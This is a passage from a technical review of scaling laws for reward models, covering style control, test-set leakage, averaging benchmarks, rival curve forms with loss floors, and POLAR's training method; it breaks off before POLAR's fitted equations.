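The Qwen team suspected that style explained the flat results on taste. They split a validation set, from the same StackExchange source as the training data, by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Where the longer answer won, the model was already 82% accurate very early in training and stayed about there. Where the shorter answer won, accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Early models relied on length more than the voters did, and extra data mostly taught them when to ignore it.

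This makes the measured slope depend on the mix of comparisons. If accuracy is flat on one group and rising on the other, the overall slope is the rising group's slope times its share of the test set. A test in which the shorter response wins 60% of the time will show twice the slope of one in which it wins 30% of the time, even if the models' accuracy on each kind of comparison is the same in both tests. On a taste test whose raters like long answers, a model can lose accuracy by relying less on length.

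To separate style from content, the team added a style term to the margin $\Delta$:

$$R=\alpha\,\Delta+\beta\cdot Z,$$

where $Z$ holds the differences between the two responses in length and in the number of Markdown lists, headers and bold passages. They chose $\alpha$ and the four weights in $\beta$ to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss of $R$. The version without style control sets $\beta$ to zero but still refits $\alpha$, the scale of the scores.

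Style control barely changed the results on HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators followed written guidelines. It changed them a lot on the Chatbot Arena votes and the GPT-4 labels, and the change grew with both model size and the amount of training data. With control, the 72B model beat the 7B model on the taste tests, except on the GPT-4 labels, where it did slightly worse. Style therefore explains much of the lack of a trend with model size, but not the lack of a trend with training data, which the team leaves as an open question.

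Style control can also remove a trend. Some of the paper's models were fine-tuned from the Qwen2.5 checkpoints on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons, without the StackExchange stage. The table gives their accuracy at 7B and 72B.

| Test set | No style control, 7B → 72B | Style control, 7B → 72B |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat (planted errors) | 51.9% → 77.5% | 78.3% → 81.0% |
| OffsetBias (planted flaws) | 63.8% → 76.3% | 78.9% → 83.1% |
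| MMLU-Pro (verifiable answers) | 63.2% → 70.0% | 63.6% → 70.2% |
| Chatbot Arena votes (taste) | 62.1% → 62.2% | 63.3% → 64.8% |

On RM-Bench chat, a tenfold increase in model size adds about 26 points without style control and fewer than three with it, probably because the style weights are fitted to the test's own labels. If the flawed response tends to be longer or more polished, the regression corrects for this in a way the small model could not have done itself. That correction isn't available when the reward model is training an assistant, so the results without style control are probably more relevant for planted-flaw tests. RM-Bench's chat set also has only 129 comparisons, and fitting five parameters to a test this small lowers the loss by about 0.02 through chance alone. It is safer to fit the style weights on separate comparisons, as with the score scale.

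The choice of test also changes how much data appears useful. The team used its models to pick the best of 256 responses and had AI judges grade the choices. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge's scores correlated strongly with response length, the 72B model did best after 0.6 million training comparisons. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to favor concise answers, it kept improving until about 10 million.

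### Comparisons held out from the training source

The simplest test set is a random slice of the training source. A curve fitted to it predicts how well larger models will do on more comparisons from the same people about similar prompts. Bai and colleagues' accuracy formula is fitted this way, as is the power law for validation loss in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025). Such curves tend to be smooth, but they can stay smooth while the reward model gets no better at the task it is meant for. In *WorldPM*, validation accuracy rose with model size and data over the same range in which results on its taste tests stopped improving.

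The test labels are as noisy as the training labels, so the loss floor is usually high, but it is the same at every point on the ladder. A researcher can find the exact floor by simulating the annotators. Aouad and colleagues treated a fixed 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and, in their noisy-label experiments, drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability implied by its scores. They used this set-up to study the reward gained by optimisation, but it would also give an exact floor for held-out loss. However, the resulting law would describe agreement with another model.

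Leakage happens most easily through shared prompts. When a source has several comparisons per question, a random split puts the same question, and often the same response, in both the training and held-out sets. Splitting by prompt prevents this, but it doesn't help with shortcuts present throughout a source, which are harder to notice. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) found one in a popular set of 80,000 comparisons. In roughly 30% of them, the rejected response contained a special marker from the chat format and the accepted response didn't. A reward model could get all of those comparisons right from the marker alone, which would raise its score on a held-out slice of the same data.

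Held-out comparisons can also leak through pretraining. Forum pages are common in pretraining text, so the starting checkpoint's training data may include the answers, and perhaps the vote counts, from a held-out set of forum comparisons. Larger models generally memorise more of their pretraining text, so the leak would grow with model size and look like a scaling effect.

Reporting an outside test alongside the held-out one exposes some of these problems. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports results on 2,000 held-out comparisons from its training source and uses RewardBench 2 as the outside test. The two results can diverge as models grow. *SoliReward* (2025) trained reward models for generated video at 1, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Most of the improvement came between 1B and 8B, and the margin on outside comparisons shrank at 14B. The paper suggests that the largest model may be overfitting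 a dataset too small for it. That is plausible, but a smaller margin could also reflect a change in the scale of the scores, so accuracy or a rescaled loss would be better evidence.

### Outside benchmarks

Public benchmarks test reward models on a mixture of comparisons, often across chat, safety, mathematics and code. A scaling law fitted to scores on one benchmark predicts performance on that mixture, which has some bearing on practical use. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores are a strong signal of how well a reward model will do in best-of-N selection, and that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning.

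Testing a data ladder on an outside benchmark measures how well the training data matches the benchmark as well as the effect of scale. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained small scoring layers on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on one, UltraFeedback. Accuracy depended on the size of the learned margins and on "connectivity", a measure of how well the training comparisons cover the ones in the test. Margins alone did not explain some of the differences between datasets. So if the loss stops falling on an outside test, the model may have hit a limit, or the training source may have little more information relevant to that test. A second data source would help distinguish these explanations.

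Label noise varies widely between benchmarks, but it doesn't explain every flat scaling curve. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) assembled comparisons of creative writing in which the two texts were matched on objective quality, leaving mostly taste to separate them. Reward models that return a score were right 52.7% of the time, barely above chance, and 27B models did worse than 7B ones. The paper suggests that current scaling laws may not apply to subjective preferences. But judges that wrote out their reasoning first reached 81.8% on the same benchmark, so the labels were largely predictable. The score-based models' low accuracy is better explained by the models and their training data, whatever the model size, than by disagreement between readers.

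Other benchmarks are too easy or too small. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), larger reward models, from 7B to 72B, trained assistants that scored higher on Arena Hard. Yet the team considers RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, relatively saturated, with scores typically above 90. A curve fitted to RewardBench scores would flatten while the reward models were still becoming more useful. Individual categories can also be too small. Chen and colleagues list 129 samples for RM-Bench chat and 228 for RM-Bench code. At 75% accuracy, 129 independent comparisons give a standard error of 3.8 percentage points.

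Public benchmarks also leak into pretraining data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists each benchmark's release date and excludes MT-Bench, RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE, which were all public before its base models came out in January 2025. Excluding benchmarks by release date is crude but easy to do, and it matters most for a ladder that mixes older small models with newer large ones.

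Researchers also leak test information when they use test results to make training decisions. *WorldPM* chose StackExchange over Reddit and Quora because a 7B model trained on it scored best on PPE, RMB, RewardBench and RM-Bench, and 10 of the 12 test sets in the scaling study come from those four benchmarks. Choosing the source this way probably raises the whole curve more than it changes the slope, but we can't tell from the study how a source chosen without those benchmarks would have scaled.

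### Pairs with verified answers

A third option is to use comparisons whose labels don't depend on human opinion. PPE's objective sets pair a correct response with an incorrect one, both sampled from strong models, on questions with known answers. The labels have almost no noise, so the loss floor is close to zero and the accuracy ceiling is close to 100%. This makes the curve easier to fit, because the floor doesn't have to be estimated.

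The pairs can still contain shortcuts, because correct and incorrect responses may differ in style. The *WorldPM* team noticed unusually unstable results on MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems, and traced them to one of the four models that had generated its responses. Among Claude 3 Haiku's responses, the correlation between correctness and length was −0.62, compared with −0.13 to +0.05 for the other three models. A reward model would have scored well on those pairs if it favored short answers, even without understanding the code, and badly if it favored long ones. The team removed the Claude 3 Haiku pairs.

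Leakage here usually means that the question and its answer were in the base model's pretraining data. A 72B model that has memorised the solution to a published mathematics problem can pick the right response without checking the reasoning. Even without memorisation, telling right from wrong takes knowledge that comes mostly from pretraining, so comparing model sizes on verified pairs largely measures the base models' knowledge. That could be why training on 15 million comparisons did not improve the 1.5B model on any of the six sets.

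The larger objection is that the tests with the cleanest labels and the most regular scaling cover the work that reward models are least needed for. *WorldPM* points out that developers can now reward correct mathematics and code with rules that check the answer, and that they need a reward model most in matters of taste, where no rule exists. Verified pairs are good for checking that a training pipeline behaves sensibly across sizes, but a noisier test of human preferences is better for predicting how useful a larger reward model will be for open-ended chat, even though its curve is harder to fit.

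### Averaging over test sets

Many papers average several benchmarks into one score and look for a trend in the average. Chen and colleagues trained 7B, 14B and 32B judges that write out their reasoning, averaged their results over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, and fitted a straight line to the relative improvement over the untrained model. They extended the line to 3B and 72B and said the results "strongly support a scaling law". Their appendix breaks the accuracies down by category.

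| Test | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three benchmarks | 73.9% | 77.8% | 81.2% |
| RM-Bench code | 54.6% | 60.6% | 66.8% |
| RM-Bench chat | 66.6% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| RewardBench chat | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.3% |

The average climbs smoothly, but code climbs faster, RM-Bench chat jumps and then stops improving, and RewardBench chat is nearly flat because there is little room left to improve. Predicting a 72B judge's performance from the average would probably give too high an estimate for chat and too low an estimate for code.

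An average can also hide scaling on individual tests. The same paper cites the InternLM2 reward models as a case where size brings no advantage, since the 20B model averages 73.6% and the 7B model 73.9%. But the 20B model is 2.6 points better on RewardBench and 1.2 better on RM-Bench, and 4.2 worse on RMB. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) shows the same effect in a series of models all trained on the same 26 million comparisons. From 0.6B to 8B, accuracy on four tests rose by 14.3, 7.8, 1.0 and 0.0 points, an average of 5.8.

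The form of the curve suffers as well. If every test set follows a log-linear curve, the average is log-linear too, with the average slope. Power laws don't combine this way. If the loss on test set $k$ is $A_k N^{-\alpha_k}$ and the set has weight $w_k$ in the average, the average has no single exponent. Its local exponent at scale $N$ is

$$\alpha(N)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\alpha_k\,A_k N^{-\alpha_k}}{\sum_k w_k\,A_k N^{-\alpha_k}}.$$

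The tests that improve quickly contribute less and less to the total, so $\alpha(N)$ falls toward the smallest exponent. A curve fitted at small scale therefore overestimates the improvement at large scale.

Suppose the loss on one test falls as a power law with exponent 0.15, the loss on another stays at 0.62, and a researcher fits a single power law to the average of the two losses at the first four data sizes.

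| Training data (relative) | Falling test | Flat test | Average | Fitted power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.610 | 0.607 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.620 | 0.554 | 0.557 |
| 16 | 0.396 | 0.620 | 0.508 | 0.511 |
| 64 | 0.322 | 0.620 | 0.471 | 0.468 |
| 4,096 (extrapolated) | 0.172 | 0.620 | 0.396 | 0.361 |

The fit is within about 0.003 over the measured range, with an $R^2$ of 0.997 on the logarithm of the loss. Neither test has the fitted exponent of 0.062, though a reader would take the fit for a scaling law with that exponent. The extrapolation misses the average by 0.035 and each individual test by much more.

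Psychologists faced this problem long ago. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) recounts their debate over whether individuals improve along exponential curves whose average only looks like a power law. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) argues that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often the learner meets different situations, and that a long tail of rare situations produces a power law. This claim is theoretical, but if it holds for reward models, changing the mix of comparisons in a test could change the form of the curve as well as its slope. Even the curve for a single test set is an average of different curves, as the split by length showed.

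Some recent studies examine each test separately. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) used preferences to train models to rank products for online shoppers. On a test of whether they respected a hierarchy of product attributes, accuracy rose from 31.7% at 0.6B to 47.5% at 4B and 54.3% at 8B. On a test of keeping to a budget, the 8B model did worse than the 4B model, and the paper notes that its pooled chart had conflated the two patterns. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), a study of AI agents, found that the ordering of its models by size reversed between two sets of questions. It declined to report any ordering, arguing that a genuine effect of scale would not change sign between tests of the same models. The harmlessness results above suggest that a genuine effect can change sign, but the study was right not to report an ordering, because 132 and 333 questions were too few to distinguish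 a real reversal from noise.

A developer who needs a single number can fit each test set separately, extrapolate each fit to the target scale, and then average the predictions. The weights should reflect the prompts the assistant will receive in use, because equal weights reflect only how many categories the benchmark's designers included.

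## Which curve to fit

For held-out loss, the safest default is a power law that falls toward a positive floor, because it is the only common curve that allows for noise in the labels. A straight line in the logarithm of scale usually fits a short series of scales about as well with fewer constants, but its predictions can drop below the floor not far outside the measured range. Most published reward-model fits have no floor.

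### Curves for one scaled quantity

Let $x$ be whatever grows along the ladder, either the model's parameters or its training comparisons. Three curves cover most published fits:

$$\text{log-linear: } a+b\ln x,\qquad \text{pure power law: } A\,x^{-\alpha},\qquad \text{power law plus constant: } E+A\,x^{-\alpha}.$$

The log-linear form is popular because it is easy to fit with ordinary linear regression and its slope converts directly into points of accuracy per doubling. It is also plausible over a moderate range. If each doubling raises the average margin by a fixed amount, and individual margins vary widely, then a similar share of comparisons flips from wrong to right each time. That can't continue once few wrong comparisons remain.

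The pure power law comes from pretraining. Each doubling of scale removes the same proportion of the loss, so the measurements lie on a straight line on log-log axes. Sengupta and colleagues describe the most common scaling law as a sum of such terms, one for each scaled quantity, usually fitted to cross-entropy loss by least squares or a similar optimiser.

The power law plus constant models only the loss above a floor $E$ as a power law. The matching form for pairwise accuracy is $C-Bx^{-\gamma}$, where $C$ is the accuracy ceiling.

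### Why the curves look alike on a short ladder

Pick a reference scale $x_1$ inside the ladder, let $c$ be the excess loss there, and write $u=\ln(x/x_1)$. The power law plus constant becomes

$$E+c\,e^{-\alpha u}=E+c-c\alpha\,u+\tfrac12 c\alpha^2u^2-\dots$$

To first order in $u$, this is a log-linear curve with slope $-b$, where $b=c\alpha$. The measured slope therefore determines only the product of the excess $c$ and the exponent $\alpha$, so a high floor with a large exponent can give the same slope as a low floor with a small one.

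The three curves turn out to be one family. With $L_1$ as the loss at $x_1$, we can write all of them as

$$L(x)=L_1-b\,\frac{1-(x/x_1)^{-\alpha}}{\alpha},\qquad \text{with a floor at } L_1-\frac{b}{\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the fraction approaches $\ln(x/x_1)$ and the floor goes to minus infinity, which gives the log-linear curve. The pure power law has its floor at zero, but with real preference labels the floor is well above zero.

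Only the bend in the curve can tell these cases apart. If the largest scale on the ladder is $R$ times the smallest, the best straight line misses the true curve by at most about

$$\frac{\alpha\ln R}{16}$$

of the total fall in loss. For an exponent of 0.25 and a sixteenfold range, that is 4.3% of the fall.

Suppose the true loss is $0.50+0.06\,x^{-0.25}$ and a researcher measures it without error at $x=1,2,4,8$ and 16. The loss falls from 0.560 to 0.530 over this range. The table shows what happens when the researcher fits different curves to these values and extrapolates to $x=1{,}024$, where the true loss is 0.511.

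| Fitted curve | Largest error on the five sizes | Prediction at $x=1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 0.0013 | 0.484 |
| Pure power law | 0.0013 | 0.487 |
| Power law plus constant, floor set to 0.48 | 0.0005 | 0.505 |
| Power law plus constant, floor set to 0.51 | 0.0006 | 0.515 |

The log-linear curve and the pure power law are both wrong, but they have $R^2$ values of 0.990 and 0.991. The pure power laws in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* have similar values, 0.989 and 0.991. Based on the relationship between loss and accuracy in Lin and colleagues' results, an error of 0.0013 in the loss corresponds to less than 0.1 points of accuracy. Three of their runs that differed only in random seed were up to 0.6 points apart, so no realistic experiment on this ladder would reveal the bend.

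The pure power law's exponent is also misleading. The fit gives 0.020 instead of the excess loss's true exponent of 0.25 because it treats the irreducible loss of 0.50 as reducible. Two test sets with different irreducible losses will therefore give different exponents even if the excess loss falls equally fast on both.

The last two rows suggest fixing the floor at several plausible values. Annotator agreement gives a range for the floor, such as the earlier estimate of 0.513 to 0.557 for Anthropic's data. A researcher can fit the other two constants at each value in that range and report the spread of predictions. Here, misjudging the floor by 0.01 or 0.02 changed the prediction by less than 0.01, whereas ignoring it caused an error of about 0.025. Cycles in people's preferences would raise the true floor, so the range should extend above the estimate from annotator agreement.

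### Where each curve fails

A log-linear accuracy curve eventually passes the accuracy ceiling and then 100%, and a log-linear loss curve eventually goes negative, which is impossible for an average negative log probability. Checking for negative loss is a weak test, because a curve can drop below the true floor well before it reaches zero. In the example above, the line drops below the floor at about 14 times the largest measured size but reaches zero only after about 75 doublings. The pure power law never goes negative, but it still crosses the floor at about 17 times the largest size.

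The power law plus constant has the opposite problem. As $x$ shrinks, its predicted loss rises without limit, although an uninformed reward model need not score worse than $\ln 2$, or 0.693. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, deal with this kind of limit by adding reciprocals. For a reward model their device gives

$$L=E+\left[\frac{1}{A\,x^{-\alpha}}+\frac{1}{\ln 2-E}\right]^{-1}.$$

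At large scale the first term in the brackets dominates and the curve is the ordinary power law plus constant, while at small scale the second term dominates and the loss levels off at $\ln 2$. With $E=0.50$, $A=6$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the uncapped curve gives a loss of 1.10 at 100 comparisons, and the capped one gives 0.646. The cap adds no constants to fit, because $\ln 2$ is known in advance, but it only makes sense for losses computed after refitting the scale of the scores.

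### Two scaled quantities at once

To decide between more comparisons and a larger model, a developer needs a curve in both the parameters $N$ and the comparisons $D$. The two usual choices add one term for each:

$$a+b_N\ln N+b_D\ln D\qquad\text{or}\qquad E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The second curve, a sum of power laws, is Hoffmann's pretraining equation with comparisons in place of tokens. Caballero and colleagues credit the form to Rosenfeld and colleagues, who used it in 2019 for model size and dataset size.

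These curves differ most when model size is much larger than dataset size, or the reverse. In the log-linear version, enough data can always make up for a small model. With the constants Bai and colleagues fitted, a 13-million-parameter reward model would match one with 52 billion parameters if it had 48 times as many comparisons. In the power-law version, a small model's loss can't fall below $E+A/N^{\alpha}$ however much data it gets. *WorldPM* gives some support to such a limit, since its 1.5B model did not improve on any of the verifiable-answer tests with up to 15 million comparisons.

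Neither curve lets the value of a comparison depend on the size of the model. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reported smaller gains for larger models, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that larger reward models generally improved faster with more data. The log-linear curve can represent either result with one extra term, $b_{ND}\ln N\ln D$. The sum of power laws needs a product term, which Caballero and colleagues include:

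$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+\frac{G}{N^{\gamma}D^{\delta}}.$$

This formula has eight constants instead of five. Caballero and colleagues' full formula adds more to handle curves that change slope partway, overfitting, and settings such as the learning rate. They tested it by fitting small runs and predicting larger ones. On the pretraining data from Hoffmann's team, its typical error in predicted loss was about 0.4%, against 1.7% for the sum of power laws. The sum of power laws was not the most accurate on any of the language tasks they tried.

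An error of 1.7% would be serious for a reward model. At a loss of 0.55, it is about 0.009, which could be as large as the improvement from doubling scale. However, the comparison does not show that reward-model researchers should use the larger formula, because the team tested its own proposal and none of its language tests involved reward models. Pretraining researchers can also measure hundreds of runs, whereas reward-model ladders often have three to seven sizes, which is too few to estimate eight constants.

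### Anthropic's log-linear formula

The best-known reward-model curve is the formula given earlier for Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons, in which accuracy is about $0.72+0.007\log(P/10^{11})+0.015\log(D/(8\times10^{4}))$. They called it a rough fit and gave no error bars or $R^2$. They fit only the helpfulness data because scaling was more predictable there than when harmlessness data was mixed in, and they thought the harmlessness data came from a different distribution. The 0.72 is a small extrapolation, because it is the predicted accuracy of a 100-billion-parameter model and their largest had 52 billion.

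Bai and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm, and the choice changes the predicted gain by a factor of 2.3. Doubling the comparisons adds 1.0 point if the logarithm is natural but only 0.45 points if it is base 10. The logarithm is very likely natural, because two approximations elsewhere in the paper are correct only for natural logarithms. The team writes that $\log 64$ is about 4.2. They also write that $(\log 10)/400$ is about $1/174$ when they convert between reward-model scores and Elo ratings, a scale for comparing players. They could still have used a different convention in this formula.

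The base of the logarithm also determines when the formula starts to predict accuracies above 100%. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the natural-log version reaches 100% at about $10^{13}$ comparisons and the base-10 version at about $4\times10^{23}$. The natural-log version passes the accuracy ceiling much sooner. The earlier estimate from annotator agreement put that ceiling at no more than 75.5%, which the formula passes at about 825,000 comparisons, ten times its reference dataset. That estimate may be too low. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample behind it was unrepresentative, because their reward models were several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. If the ceiling is 80%, the natural-log version passes it at about 17 million comparisons. *WorldPM* has already trained on almost that many, although from a different source.

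The log-linear form also failed on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected in 2020. Accuracy seemed to change abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues suggested that the break might be related to the summaries coming from a 6-billion-parameter model.

If that guess is right, the helpfulness formula could fit smoothly at smaller sizes and still miss a break at the top of the measured range or beyond it. Almost all of Anthropic's own comparisons contained responses from 52-billion-parameter models, the largest size on the ladder, and any break would be near the size of the model that wrote the responses. The explanation is untested, but a researcher could check it by training the same ladder on responses written by models of different sizes and seeing whether the break moves.

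A curve that allows for one break is

$$L=E+A\,x^{-\alpha_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x^{\alpha_1}}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-f},$$

a one-variable version of Caballero and colleagues' formula. The exponent is $\alpha_0$ at small scale and $\alpha_0+\alpha_1$ at large scale, $d$ sets where the change happens, and $f$ sets how sharp it is. That makes six constants for Anthropic's seven sizes. With sizes about a factor of four apart, only two of them are at or above 13 billion parameters, so the slope beyond the break would depend on two points. In a simulation with no measurement noise, Caballero and colleagues found that a fit could predict past a break only if some of the measurements were close enough to it. More runs at small sizes would therefore not have helped much.

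### Choosing a curve by advance prediction

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward rises and then falls as an assistant is optimised harder against a reward model, and they chose their curves mainly by how well they extrapolated. A 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human judge and labelled the comparisons for reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised assistant and the original. For best-of-N selection, they proposed $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ from data up to $N=1{,}000$ before testing it at $N=60{,}000$. For reinforcement learning, they settled on $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, even though its slope is infinite at $d=0$. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixed the slope but made extrapolation substantially worse. Replacing it with a power, $d^{\gamma}$, added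 a constant to fit, and the best fits had a small $\gamma$, for which a power and a logarithm are nearly the same curve. The coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the reward model's size, but less cleanly with the amount of data. This may partly be because reward models of every size had losses close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and more data helped only beyond that threshold. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. No single log-linear curve or power law can describe both the flat part and the improvement after it.

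### A direct test of rival curves

Most papers fit one curve and report how well it fits, but Aouad and colleagues fitted four curves to the same measurements of gains in true reward, as scored by their 70-billion-parameter judge. The smaller reward models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the number of comparisons, $M$, ranged from 600 to 300,000.

For each trained model, they applied best-of-N selection to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average true reward at any N. They then fitted $a+b\,f(M)$ to ten of these peaks, so every candidate $f$ had two constants. The table gives the $R^2$ for the 0.6B reward model. Exact labels always preferred the response with the higher true reward. The noisy labels were the random draws described earlier, and about a third of them differed from the exact ones.

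| $f(M)$ | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| $M$ | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The bottom two curves are clearly wrong. The top two are tied, and the paper's significance test doesn't distinguish them for the 0.6B model with either kind of label. The abstract's claims are stronger than these results support. According to the abstract, the square-root-logarithmic law has an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99, outperforms the alternatives, and is robust to noise. Its $R^2$ is 0.970 to 0.992 in the six settings with exact labels, but only 0.947 to 0.963 in the four with noisy labels. In the two noisy settings with the 0.6B model, $\log M$ fits slightly better.

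The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ is stronger with larger models and exact labels, where it fit significantly better than $\log M$ for both the 1.7B and 4B models (adjusted p = 0.002 in one 4B setting). With noisy labels, the 1.7B model's $R^2$ under best-of-N was 0.963 for $\sqrt{\log M}$ and 0.957 for $\log M$. Under an alternative optimisation method, the values were 0.953 and 0.948, and the difference was not significant. The team suggests that noise has to average out over more comparisons before the predicted curve is clear. That is possible, but human labels are noisy, so the noisy settings are more relevant.

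We should expect a tie because the two curves have similar shapes. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a straight line in $\log M$ can follow $\sqrt{\log M}$ to within about 2% of the total rise. The curves separate slowly after that. At 30 million comparisons, the rise since $M=600$ would be 74% larger than at 300,000 under $\log M$, and 59% larger under $\sqrt{\log M}$. The test rejects a power of 0.5, but a power of 0.05 would be almost indistinguishable from a logarithm between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the paper did not try a curve that levels off.

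The best argument for $\sqrt{\log M}$ is theoretical. Suppose the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ responses is then about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the average. Finding it by comparing every pair takes $M \approx m^2/2$ comparisons, so $\ln m$ is roughly half of $\ln M$ and the gain grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Aouad and colleagues prove that no method can beat this by more than a constant factor. But real rewards are not exactly normal. On the four prompts they examined, true rewards were skewed toward low values, which could mean that exceptionally good responses are rarer than the theory assumes.

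The fitted curve also differs slightly from the theoretical upper bound, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$, where $p$ measures how much comparisons on one prompt help with another. The unknown $p$ is inside the logarithm in the bound, but the fit moves it outside, into the constant $a$.

The number of prompts and training updates also grows along the horizontal axis. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons and each update used 600, so the smallest dataset had two prompts and gave the model one update, while the largest had 1,000 prompts and gave it 500 updates. Some of the gain at the low end may come from more updates or more varied prompts, although Gao and colleagues' experiment with repeated passes suggests that updates alone contribute little.

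### Other published fits

The table lists the main curves that researchers have fitted or claimed for reward models since 2022.

| Source | Scaled quantity | Fitted quantity | Curve | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Model size and comparisons | Pairwise accuracy | Log-linear in each, added | 3 |
| Gao and colleagues | Model size | Coefficients of the true-reward curve | Roughly logarithmic | Not reported |
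| *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* | Model size or compute | Held-out loss | Pure power law | 2 for each |
| *WorldPM* | Comparisons | Held-out loss | Described as a power law | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Model size | Relative improvement over the untrained judge | Straight line | 2 |
| Aouad and colleagues | Comparisons | Peak true reward | $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ | 2 |
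| Raychev and colleagues | Judge size and assistant size | Elo rating of the trained assistant | Log-linear in each, added | 6 |

None of these fits includes a loss floor or an accuracy ceiling. The published accuracy and loss curves can therefore describe the measured range but will predict impossible results if extrapolated far enough. The omission matters less for a true reward or an Elo rating, because neither has a fixed upper limit.

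Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line to judges of three sizes, but the predictions of such a line depend heavily on the choice of horizontal axis. If we fit the judges' average accuracies instead of the relative improvements that the team used, a line in the number of parameters predicts 92.4% at 72 billion parameters, and a line in the logarithm of that number predicts 85.3%. Both lines pass within 1.2 percentage points of all three measurements, although the logarithmic one fits better. A line has two constants, so three measurements provide little evidence about whether it is the wrong shape.

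Raychev and colleagues' fit is the only one in the table that covers the size of the assistant as well as the size of its judge. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge rated the trained assistants, and the team fitted the Elo ratings as

$$b_0+b_P\log P+b_R\log R,$$

where $P$ is the size of the assistant and $R$ the size of the judge. All three constants took different values for judges that reasoned before answering and for those that answered directly. For direct-answer judges, doubling the assistant's size added 186 Elo points to the best rating and doubling the judge's size added 145. A lead of 145 points corresponds to winning about 70% of head-to-head comparisons.

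The team describes the fit as a summary of its own measurements rather than a general law, and gives good reasons. It fitted six constants to sixteen measurements, used the same judge to rate the assistants and to choose which checkpoints counted, and did no repeat runs. The experiment varied the size of either the assistant or the judge, but never both, keeping the other at 4 billion parameters. It therefore can't show whether a larger assistant benefits more from a larger judge, and the curve assumes that it doesn't.

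Even inside the measured range, the fit is too coarse to guide a choice between doubling the size of the assistant and doubling the size of the judge. When both start at 4 billion parameters and each run is scored by the average of its five best ratings, the fit predicts that doubling the assistant is better by 40 points if the judge answers directly and by 3 points if it reasons first. In the measurements, doubling the assistant was better by 132 points when the judge answered directly, and doubling the judge was better by 86 points when it reasoned first.

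## How wide a range of sizes the fit needs

The range of model sizes has to be wide enough for the bend in the loss curve to show above the noise. With five model sizes and one training run at each, the largest model should usually be at least fifty times the size of the smallest, and sometimes several hundred times. Many published fits use a much narrower range. For example, the power laws fitted to POLAR, the family of reward models in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, have R² values of about 0.99, but the model sizes span only a factor of 20.

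### How POLAR trains a reward model

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University developed POLAR (Policy Discriminative Learning). It trains a reward model to detect whether two responses came from the same policy (the language model that generates the responses).

To make one training example, the team took a passage of up to 1,024 tokens from ordinary pretraining text and picked two language models at random from a pool. One model, call it A, wrote two continuations of the passage, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The other wrote one, $b$. The reward model reads the passage, the reference $a_1$ and a candidate, and returns a score $r$. Its loss on the example is

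$$\ln\left(1+e^{-\left[r(a_1,a_2)\,-\,r(a_1,b)\right]}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that the winning response is the one from the same source as the reference instead of the one a person preferred.

The team expects such a score to work as a reward because of a result from reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best policy under that penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The reward is therefore $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the best policy and under the starting model, plus a constant. So a score for how much a response looks like it came from a desired policy is a kind of reward. In practice, the reference is a good response from a person or a strong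 model, and the assistant earns reward for responses that resemble it.

The first training stage needs no human labels, so its training set can be very large. A pool of 131 pretrained models and checkpoints and 53 chat models generated 3.6 trillion tokens. Only the short fine-tuning stage that follows uses human judgement, on 150,000 examples. People ranked three responses to each prompt, and the model learned to score the second-best response above the worst, using the best as the reference.

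### The two equations and their units

For the scaling study, the team trained five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens. They fitted the validation loss against the number of parameters $N$ and, separately, against training compute $C$:

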